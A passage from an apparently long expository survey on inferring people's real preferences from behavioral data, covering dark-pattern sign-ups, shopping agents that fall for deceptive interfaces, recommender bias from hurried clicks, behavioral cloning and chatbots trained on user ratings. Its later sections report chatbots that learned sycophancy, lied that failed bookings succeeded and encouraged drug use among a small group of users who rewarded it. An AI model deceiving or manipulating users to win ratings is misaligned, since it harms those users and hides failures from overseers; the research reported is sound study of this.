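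Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether the pages had misled people. Amazon didn't admit wrongdoing and said that the company and its executives "have always followed the law" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*). The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. That figure combines people who never meant to join with people who joined willingly and later struggled to leave, and it doesn't identify who was in which group.

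The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) provided automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who had enrolled in Prime through certain pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Many others had to file a claim. Under the settlement, the enrollment page and low use served as signs that someone hadn't wanted the membership. This rule would also have paid a person who joined deliberately and then forgot about the membership, but not one who joined by mistake and then ordered a parcel every month.

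*Amazon Prime Settlement Deadline Passed* (Levine, 2026) reports that a revised order in September 2026 raised the maximum refund to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic. A refund therefore does not prove that a particular customer was misled.

### Cancellations, refunds and non-use

What people do after signing up can improve a guess about whether they meant to. In the invented example, suppose that 10 of the 100 plain-page subscribers cancel within a week, compared with 85 of the 250 on the misleading page. If the hidden link deterred nobody from subscribing, and the 100 people on the misleading page who would have joined anyway also cancel at a rate of 10%, then the other 150 account for 75 of the 85 cancellations.

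| Subscribers from the misleading page | Would have joined anyway | Joined because of the design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled within a week | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Stayed | 90 | 75 | 165 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 250 |

Someone who canceled quickly has an 88% chance of having joined because of the design, compared with 45% for someone who stayed. Treating everyone who stayed as a willing customer would therefore leave 75 doubtful labels in the data. Some of those 75 people may like the service, and others may not have noticed the charge.

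This signal is much weaker when a company makes it hard to cancel. If cancelling takes six screens and most people give up on the third, those who give up remain subscribers and look loyal in the data. The company can recover part of the signal by recording when someone first clicks "cancel", even if they never finish.

Refund requests often include a reason. "I never signed up for this" is close to a direct statement about intention, though the person makes it afterward and has money to gain from it. People also return things they meant to buy, such as shoes that don't fit. The company's policy affects the number of refunds in the log too, because people who know they can't get their money back may not ask.

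Non-use is weaker evidence that someone enrolled by mistake, because the gym members who paid for months without visiting had intended to exercise. Conversely, someone who enrolled in a shipping plan without realizing it may get free delivery on their next order and then appear in the log as an active member.

Cookie requests leave none of these signals, because people who consent get nothing they could return for a refund or visibly use. For choices like this, comparing page versions may be the only option. A company with only one design can still compare sign-ups before and after a redesign, but prices or the season may also have changed. Randomly assigning people to page versions avoids that problem. It also makes the other signals more informative, because a high cancellation rate is much stronger evidence that a page misled people when those who saw a plain page canceled less often.

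### AI agents on the same pages

AI agents that shop and fill in forms for people encounter the same misleading designs. Their users usually give them written instructions, so a researcher can check, for example, whether the user asked for extra insurance that ends up in the cart.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) gave agents 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30 on a page that had already selected premium shipping. On the 600 tasks that used artificial websites, the dark pattern worked on agents between 60% and 79% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. Without the dark patterns, neither agents nor people ever ended up with the unwanted result. Each unwanted result can therefore be attributed to the design, which wasn't possible for the video service's sign-ups because 10% of its visitors signed up on the plain page.

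Agents and people were vulnerable to different designs. Obstruction worked on agents at least 86% of the time and on people 44% of the time. People were most vulnerable to added costs and products they hadn't chosen, which worked on them 55% of the time. A store therefore can't assume that a design misleads people and agents at similar rates.

Ersoy and colleagues found a lower average. Their six agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time, with rates from 12% to 72%. The agents that were best at completing tasks were also the most susceptible, partly because weak agents often got stuck before they reached the misleading step. The agent with the 12% rate neither finished the task nor fell for the dark pattern in 66% of its runs, so its low rate isn't evidence that it could recognize one.

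In tests reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two agents noted in their written reasoning that a box for sharing information was already ticked, but left it ticked. Only a third of the people who did this task themselves avoided the trap, compared with 80% of those who watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent doing it and could stop the agent. Supervision improved the results for 10 of the 16 designs and worsened them for two, but each percentage came from only about 11 people. Supervisors tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and several missed misleading claims elsewhere on the page.

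A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five models on 45 shopping tasks. With a general warning that websites might not be trustworthy, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ignored every ordinary pop-up, but it checked out whenever it reached a cart containing an item it hadn't added. A detailed rule to check the cart first reduced these failures to 11%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 53% to 9%. Even with a rule to check the total, it paid every bill that the researchers had inflated by 20%, though it did better when they inflated the total by 50% or 100%.

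The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better. Researchers are also working on defenses, including the training method in *Don't Click That* (2026).

When an agent buys an unwanted warranty, the store records the purchase under the user's account. A recommender trained on such records would treat the warranty as something the user chose, although the user may never have seen the page. The agent's developer could catch the error by comparing the purchase with the user's instructions, but the store usually has only the purchase record.

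## Audits of what ranking algorithms learn from quick choices

People may choose differently when they are in a hurry, even on a page with no hidden buttons. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed comparing quick and slow actions in a log to find bad habits. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model learns from quick choices, using prejudice as their example. They argue that people favor their own group more when they choose quickly, often without wanting to, so a model trained on quick choices should favor that group more too. They assume slow choices are the better guide to preferences.

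### Choosing films against the clock

Agan and colleagues recruited 981 Americans online and asked each to pick four films from a list of 42, promising a link to watch one of them. Each film came with a real review under an invented name, as in "Amanda A. recommends". The researchers chose names that signaled race and gender and assigned them to films at random, so films whose reviewer names matched the participant's race or gender were no better on average than the others.

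Some participants had five minutes, which the instructions described as not much time, and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a less stressful clock. The rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average and the others took 5.7, so the two groups differed less in the time they used than in the time they were given.

Agan and colleagues then trained one recommender on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. Each learned from 70% of the people in its condition, using ten facts such as the film's rating, whether it was in the person's favorite genre, and the race and gender of both the participant and the supposed reviewer. Both recommenders ranked films for the same remaining participants. The researchers also repeated the experiment with 753 white men, to make it simpler to tell who belonged to whose group.

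| | Own-group lead in people's choices | Own-group lead in the recommender's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans, unrushed | 1.4 percentage points | 1.0 places |
| 981 Americans, rushed | 3.1 percentage points | 2.7 places |
| 753 white men, unrushed | 0.8 percentage points | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men, rushed | 0.5 percentage points | 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. Rushed participants were 18% more likely to choose a film with an own-group name than one without, and the recommender trained on their choices had a larger tilt than the one trained on unrushed choices. But the evidence is not very strong. In the paper's regression, the unrushed lead is 0.9 points rather than 1.4, and the difference between the conditions is 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0.

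In the second experiment, the lead in choices was not statistically significant in either condition, and it was slightly smaller in the rushed condition. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lead of more than two points in either condition, so the experiment did not confirm the effect, but it isn't evidence against it.

Even the first result has another possible explanation. Film tastes differ by race and gender, so a recommender's name could be a weak clue to whether someone will enjoy a film. Agan and colleagues reply that names should then have mattered in both conditions. But a name is quick to read, so it matters more to someone who has no time to read anything else, and one rushed participant complained that the timer left no time to read the recommendations. Rushed people may have been making sensible use of poor information. A model trained on their choices would still poorly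 predict what they would pick after reading the recommendations.

### How averaging spreads a bias

Agan and colleagues describe a click with this equation:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − bg)))

Here u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if someone from another group wrote it and 0 if someone from the user's own group did, and b is the strength of the bias, which is larger when people choose quickly. The values below are invented, and u = 1 throughout.

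| Post | b | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
| Own group | No effect | 73% |
| Other group, slow choice | 0.1 | 71% |
| Other group, fast choice | 0.4 | 65% |

The user values all three posts equally, but a model that ranks by fast clicks puts the own-group post well ahead. The other group's post would need a value of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, to rank equally with it.

The equation describes prejudice sensibly only for posts that people like. For an unwanted post with u = −1, a bias of 0.4 raises the chance of a click from 27% to 35% when the post comes from the group the user is biased against.

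A ranking model has no click rate for a new post, so it uses the average for similar posts and similar users. This can spread the bias to people who don't share it. Suppose half of users click quickly, with b = 0.4, and the other half have no bias. The first half click on 65% of the other group's posts and the second half on 73%, for an average of 69%. A model that can't tell the two kinds of user apart predicts 69% for everyone, so it puts own-group posts first even for the unbiased half. Bias can also spread from post to post. If users skip only some of the other group's posts, and the model has no data on what sets those posts apart, it will demote the rest as well.

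Averaging also increases the effect of a small bias on the ranking. In a simulation by Agan and colleagues, own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average than other posts, but click rates vary much more than that between individual posts, mostly for reasons the model can't observe. With their numbers, the own-group post has the higher actual click rate in about 56% of pairs of one own-group post and one other post. The model's predictions leave out the unobserved reasons, so it ranks the own-group post higher in about 76% of pairs.

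This could explain why the recommenders trained on the white men's choices showed clear favoritism when the choices themselves did not. It is a weaker explanation for why the rushed choices, which showed slightly less favoritism, produced the recommender that showed more. Chance may have played a part, since each condition produced only one recommender, trained on the choices of fewer than 300 people.

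Agan (2025) planned two larger experiments that could help settle the matter, in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*. In each, 1,600 white men choose five films. One experiment compares unrushed choices with choices made under a five-minute limit, and the other uses a one-minute limit, because the researchers don't know how much time pressure makes people choose automatically. Each can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points between rushed and unrushed favoritism, which is the size of the original estimate, so it could easily miss a somewhat smaller effect. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

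### News Feed and People You May Know

An audit tests a system from the outside by examining what it shows people. In 2020, Agan and colleagues audited two Facebook rankings trained on choices that they expected users to make with different amounts of thought. News Feed ranks posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, whom people choose less often and more carefully. In a survey of 300 users, respondents reported more deliberation about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations.

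For the audit, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens on a video call. An interviewer went through the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed and noted the apparent race of each poster. The user rated these posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). About 440 users also went through 60 friend suggestions.

News Feed placed posts from people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts with the same rating (standard error 0.21). Posts that the user rated one standard deviation higher gained 1.69 places, so the own-race advantage was about 70% as large. Users rated own-race posts and others almost the same. In People You May Know, own-race suggestions were 0.24 places lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an own-race advantage of more than about 0.19 places there.

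The researchers repeated the audit with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher (standard error 0.40). The difference in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, though with so few people the true figure could be as large as 0.8.

These results fit the theory, but the two products differ in much more than how quickly users choose. News Feed ranks posts, which are mostly low-stakes reading, while the other product ranks people the user has not yet added. Facebook may also use different data for each, and the researchers had no access to either algorithm. News Feed might promote posts from a user's closest friends, who may more often be of the same race. Agan and colleagues partly tested this by asking some users which posts came from relatives. Among posts from non-relatives, the own-race advantage was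 still 1.16 places, but those friends also vary in closeness.

The ratings also differed, because for friend suggestions interviewers asked users how well they knew the person, not whether they wanted to add them. Someone may know a former classmate well and have no wish to hear from them again. The audit therefore shows that People You May Know had no detectable racial bias after accounting for familiarity, but it doesn't show that the suggestions matched what users wanted. Only the film experiments varied the time pressure while keeping the rest of the task the same.

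A smaller part of the US audit examined the ten posts that each of about 100 users had most recently liked or commented on. Own-race posts made up 59.9% of these, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in users' feeds and 44.7% of the posts users rated highest. This suggests that people's reactions favored their own group more than their ratings did, but people can react only to posts they see, so earlier rankings must account for some of the difference.

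Agan and colleagues measured this kind of feedback in a third film experiment, with 757 white men who were all rushed. When the films appeared in random order, own-group names led by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When a recommender trained on earlier rushed choices set the order, the lead rose to 3.6 points. A platform that retrained its model on choices from the recommender's list would overestimate how much these men favored their own group, because the recommender had put films linked to own-group names near the top.

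### Tweets people engaged with and tweets they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether a ranking built on engagement gave people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

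Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first feed helps separate the effect of the ranking from users' decisions about whom to follow. But users might prefer the angrier tweets from those accounts and have no way to ask for them. Milli and colleagues could use the survey question to check whether users preferred those tweets.

| Measure | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed, in standard deviations |
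|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users liked the tweets it selected only slightly better overall than those they would have seen in chronological order, and they liked its political tweets less. An analyst who saw only time spent would have concluded that the ranking served users well.

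The audit did not record whether participants clicked on these tweets, so it can't show that the same person engaged with a tweet and then rejected it. That would be better evidence of a lapse. Twitter's model might also have selected some unwanted tweets because other people engaged with them.

Milli and colleagues next used the survey answers to build a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. These tweets were less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and they expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness.

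Nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets that were written by the user's political opponents or attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with. But users had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement, and they might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. In a variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side.

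On Facebook, the preference for one's own race or religion nearly disappeared when people rated posts individually, but on Twitter, the preference for one's own political side persisted when people were asked the same kind of question. This difference complicates the theory that favoritism comes from haste. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favoritism is partly deliberate. If so, designers who removed it from a recommender as an automatic bias would be overriding a considered preference, even if they had good reasons to want a less divided public.

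### Feeds built by hand

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight news posts and told them to react instinctively. Participants then acted as the algorithm, dividing ten coins among eight new posts of the same types according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources more.

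Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality type of post after giving that type one coin or none. Of the 38 people who were otherwise eligible, 34 showed a gap. That figure is weak evidence of how common lapses are. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so a single coin is close to an equal share and hardly counts as a rejection. The instructions also encouraged quick reactions.

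The researchers then interviewed 20 of the people with a gap. Each participant chose one of three invented users, such as an 18-year-old who was undecided about politics, and built that user's ideal feed from 15 real Facebook posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a range of political views as the engagement ranking did.

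The tasks were very different, which may explain why that last result seems to conflict with the tilt toward agreeable tweets. Kim and colleagues had chosen the 15 posts to include both sides' views, and participants were choosing for someone else. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the invented user wouldn't get only one kind of content. People may well recommend a more balanced mix of posts to others than they would choose for themselves.

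Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them were deliberately thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed and had time to choose carefully, but they failed to build one because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

### Whether survey answers are too flattering

If people describe themselves as fairer or more serious than they are, the gap between ratings and clicks may come from dishonest ratings rather than careless clicks. Agan and colleagues respond that their Facebook users didn't know the study was about race. When they asked 50 participants to guess its purpose, none mentioned race or bias. They add that to hide a preference, users would have had to keep track of how they had rated each group over 60 posts.

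The first reply is better than the second. Someone could hide a preference without counting anything, by being a little generous to each post from another group while an interviewer watched. Agan and colleagues also argue that answers meant to make the respondent look good should have distorted the audit of friend suggestions as much as the audit of News Feed. But people have much less opportunity to look good when they say how well they know someone than when they say whether they want to read that person's posts.

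Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure by avoiding labels such as "divisive content" and by having people build a feed for an invented user. This makes it easier to speak freely but, as they acknowledge, moves the answers further from what participants want for themselves. The coins also help, because someone who wants to look serious has to put fewer of them toward entertainment.

The Twitter answers are some evidence against the objection. People trying to appear fair-minded would presumably have said that they didn't want attacks on their political opponents, yet the tweets they preferred contained about as many of these attacks as the tweets Twitter's ranking chose. People may still have flattered themselves in other respects, such as how much serious news they want. The film experiments avoid the problem more completely because they compare rushed choices with unrushed ones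 and don't use ratings.

### Whether slower choices deserve more trust

A model may rely mostly on quick reactions even when a platform also records slower ones. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that quick reactions are more frequent, more alike from person to person and easier to predict, so a model trained for accuracy will rely on them. The article presents no new data, but its argument is a reason to check which actions a ranking depends on most.

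Agan and colleagues suggest two corrections. A platform could ask for ratings on a small sample of posts, find out which kinds get more clicks than their ratings justify, and demote those kinds everywhere. Platforms have run their own tests of ranking with survey answers. Alternatively, a platform could measure how much more people favor a kind of post in a faster action, such as pausing, than in a slower one, such as commenting, and use the difference to estimate how people would act without the bias.

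The second method needs no ratings, but it does need to know how much more biased the faster action is. In the invented example, the 65% and 71% chances of a click correspond to values of 0.6 and 0.9 for u(1 − b). If the fast bias is four times as strong as the slow one, the platform can recover the post's real value:

u = 0.9 + (0.9 − 0.6)/(4 − 1) = 1.0

If the platform wrongly assumes the fast bias is only twice as strong, it gets 0.9 + 0.3/(2 − 1) = 1.2. It then predicts a 77% chance of a click and ranks the other group's posts above equally valued own-group posts. Both assumptions fit the same clicks, which is a milder form of the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described.

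Asking people how much thought they give to each action would help rank the actions. Agan and colleagues asked 576 adults, and the answers varied considerably between actions on the same platform. But such answers don't show whether the actions people think harder about are less biased, or by how much.

Replies on X take more effort than likes or reposts, but seem to be less informative about people's values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 US users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the posts that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with them (−0.15). Likes and reposts fit people's values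 fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41. The correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans).

Writing a reply usually takes longer than liking a post, so a rule that trusted slower actions would give replies more weight. X already gives them more weight, counting a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The correlations for replies are uncertain because replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but Epstein and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people often reply to posts they object to. Someone who spends five minutes correcting a stranger may fully intend to write the reply but not want to see more posts like the one that provoked it.

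## Tests of models that imitate people or learn from their ratings

Rankings like these use predictions of people's actions to decide what to show them. A model trained by imitation performs the actions itself, so it can repeat a person's lapses as well as encourage them. Chatbot companies also train on ratings that users give during a conversation. A rating is better evidence that someone liked an answer than a click is, but people usually give it before they have tried the advice.

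### Copying lapses at their recorded rate

Behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to predict the recorded action in each situation. A perfect clone gives each action the same probability that people took it. If it chooses its actions at random according to those probabilities, it lapses as often as people did.

Developers can instead have the clone always take the most probable action. Suppose that on each of 100 evenings someone meant to watch a documentary but sometimes watched a clip. An assistant trained on a log of what they watched now picks the video.

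| Clips in the log | Clips from a clone that draws at random | Clips from a clone that takes the most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | About 20 | 0 |
| 60 of 100 | About 60 | 100 |

When the person lapses 20% of the time, the second clone follows the person's plans better than the person does. When the person lapses 60% of the time, the clone never plays a documentary, even though the person watches one on 40 evenings.

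Random slips are easier to remove than systematic lapses because they are spread across different wrong choices. If the person's thumb slips on 60 evenings but lands equally often on six other tiles, each of those tiles gets 10 evenings, and the documentary still comes first with 40. But if all 60 lapses end at the same clip, that clip comes first with 60.

More detailed data can make the problem worse. Suppose the person lapsed on only 20 evenings, the same 20 when they got home after ten. A clone that takes the most probable action and has no record of the hour will always play a documentary. If the log includes the hour, the clone will predict the person's behavior better, but it will also repeat the lapses by playing a clip whenever the person gets home late.

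Taking the most probable action also removes deliberate variety. Someone who really wants clips on one evening in five will never get them.

### Removing bad demonstrations before training

Developers can also try to delete lapses from the data. A filter can miss many lapses and still leave the intended action as the most common one. Suppose that in the 60% case it catches 45 of the 60 lapses and wrongly discards 4 of the 40 intended choices. That leaves 36 documentaries and 15 clips, so the clone that takes the most probable action now plays documentaries.

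But filtering requires a standard for judging each example. Robotics developers often have one because they set the task. If an operator steers a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, a dropped cup is a failure, and developers can rank the successful attempts by speed or smoothness. The OpenCUA team had a similar advantage when filtering recordings of computer use because its annotators had described their goals.

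Ordinary shopping and browsing logs have no assigned task. A developer training a shopping agent might keep only the sessions that ended in a purchase, assuming these were the successful ones. This rule would keep a session in which someone bought shoes on impulse and discard one in which they put the shoes in the cart but decided not to buy them. The filtered data could then contain a larger share of lapses than the original log.

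### Centaur and ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tested imitation on what they believe is the largest dataset of human behavior. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They trained a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on these transcripts and called it Centaur. The transcripts included the instructions and the results of each choice, but training penalized the model only for errors in predicting what participants did, which makes Centaur a behavioral clone of people in laboratories.

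The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Given everything one of these participants had seen and done so far, Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the participant's next choice (a geometric mean calculated from the published scores). Llama without the extra training assigned 56%, and specialized psychological models assigned 57%. Centaur predicted better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

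Centaur also reproduced people's mistakes. In one study, participants tried to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial player in economic games. They had trouble predicting the artificial player, and so did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial player. Binz and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a model of human behavior. But the participants were presumably trying to guess correctly in both cases, so an assistant built to help them would need to avoid the error Centaur copied.

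Centaur also reproduced differences between people. In a task that separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever was just rewarded, its simulated runs included both types and mixtures of the two. A model like this can represent a population of both impulsive and careful people, but it still has no label for which choices the people who made them would reject.

In another experiment, people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's predictions to find a simple rule that fit people's choices about as well as Centaur did. People partly counted the positive ratings and partly followed the most reliable expert, instead of weighing all four ratings by reliability. Someone who just counted may have been careless, or may have decided that counting was good enough for a psychology experiment. Centaur can't distinguish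 these explanations because both lead to the same choices.

### Predicting choices without the goal

The instructions in an experiment state what participants should try to do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur depended on the instructions by removing them. In one of their four tasks, participants learned which trees grow best in two gardens and pressed one key to plant a tree and another, J, to reject it. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models in all four tasks, both when the instructions were missing and when Liu and Ding replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Given only the sequence of keys people had pressed, Centaur still beat the specialized models in two tasks.

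Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. Such patterns probably explain much of its success, but it did predict significantly better with the original instructions. The missing-instruction test also left in the points that participants earned, from which a model could partly infer the goal. The recorded participants had never received the false order, so a model predicting their answers was right to ignore it. The result from the bare key presses is stronger evidence for Liu and Ding's conclusion, because no goal was left to infer.

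A clone can also make errors that people don't. Researchers usually test a model's predictions one choice at a time, giving it the person's real history before each one. When a clone acts alone, it has only its own earlier choices to go on. Suppose someone often watches several clips in a row and then goes to bed. A model that has mostly learned to repeat the last choice will predict nearly all of that person's choices correctly, but when it acts alone it will keep playing clips long after the person would have stopped.

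Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found this kind of failure in Centaur. In their task, one slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swapped after 50 rounds. The choices to be predicted came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone, it adapted weakly to the swap and in some runs never switched machines. People and animals switch within several rounds.

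In another slot-machine task, the two teams' results are harder to reconcile. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing alone, earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left, which the task was designed to measure. Both results may be correct, because a model can match people's average earnings without matching their pattern of choices.

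*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behavior, but not of cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanism. The lack of a mechanism matters a great deal for removing lapses, though little for forecasting alone.

Language models with no special training on choices raise similar doubts. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), GPT models told to act like people reproduced a group's preference for the status quo, but did poorly at predicting what a particular person would choose. When told to act with human biases, they exaggerated the effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that changes in context affected models' choices much as they affect people's, but that models differed from people in their sensitivity to the options' features. Agreement between human and model choices is therefore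 weak evidence that the same process produced both.

Labeling a choice as a mistake may not stop a model from copying it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The summaries presented loss aversion as a bias. The models then accepted or rejected a series of coin-toss bets, and they showed more loss aversion when the summaries reported more of it.

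This result is less surprising because the models were instructed to answer using only the information provided, which a model could reasonably take as a request to answer as the participants had. In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, which didn't include that instruction, the models learned that people preferred one of two equally valuable currencies. The models favored it too, though less strongly when choosing it would halve their expected payout. These experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't show what would happen if developers trained a model to avoid the choices labeled as mistakes.

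### Ratings given during a conversation

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal, a score that training tries to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

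Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company trusted the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

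OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and published no measurements of their separate effects. The episode therefore can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. It is better evidence that a model that has learned to please people in the moment will look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether it does so.

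In a cleaner comparison, Meta trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a message (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand. A randomized trial compared the versions on at least a million prompts each.

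| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert judgments. Users often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were about twice as likely as others to have received one in the training data. The heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. The users had not made a mistake in giving those hearts. They probably liked the conversation, but training rewarded the model for saying goodbye.

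A 28% rise from one heart per thousand messages is about 280 extra hearts per million, so the trial provides little information about the people who never react. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week, which is some evidence in favor of using hearts as a signal. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and return more often, so this correlation doesn't show that training for hearts would bring anyone back.

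### When a few users reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined worse effects that training on ratings could have. Language models played the users and rated a chatbot's answers, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot to give more of the answers they liked. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

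In another setting, the chatbot learned to encourage users who described temptations such as drug use, because they gave encouragement good ratings. When only 2% of users did so, it learned to recognize those users from their descriptions, encourage them, and give the others appropriate advice.

A ranking based on clicks can spread one group's bias to everyone, but this chatbot could tell users apart and mostly harmed the people whose ratings rewarded the harmful behavior. A company that checked average satisfaction or read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

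The researchers also tried using GPT-4o-mini to decide which conversations to filter out before training. This often reduced the harmful behavior but did not reliably stop it. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Adding general safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up as much as three quarters of it.

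Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people would reward it. The chatbots were also small by current standards. But the experiments show that ordinary training can produce chatbots that find and exploit such users without anyone intending it. Han and colleagues' later trial adds evidence from real users, although the behavior it uncovered was much milder.

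### Ratings given after the outcome

One remedy is to collect ratings after people know how the advice turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether a new television had the required 8K resolution. A language model supplied the training ratings. The first chatbot could earn a better rating by raising the customer's hopes. Exaggeration was less useful to the second because the simulated outcome didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed.

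The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave each a requirement for a purchase and had them consult one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether the product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. They could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
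|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, with 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable one. Users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

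Because the researchers assigned the requirement, they knew what each participant was trying to buy, which a real store usually doesn't know. But the participants were shopping for imaginary needs, and they learned the outcome in the same session. Their errors also came from false information, whereas someone who buys a television they can't afford, knowing what it costs and does, would learn nothing new from this kind of feedback.

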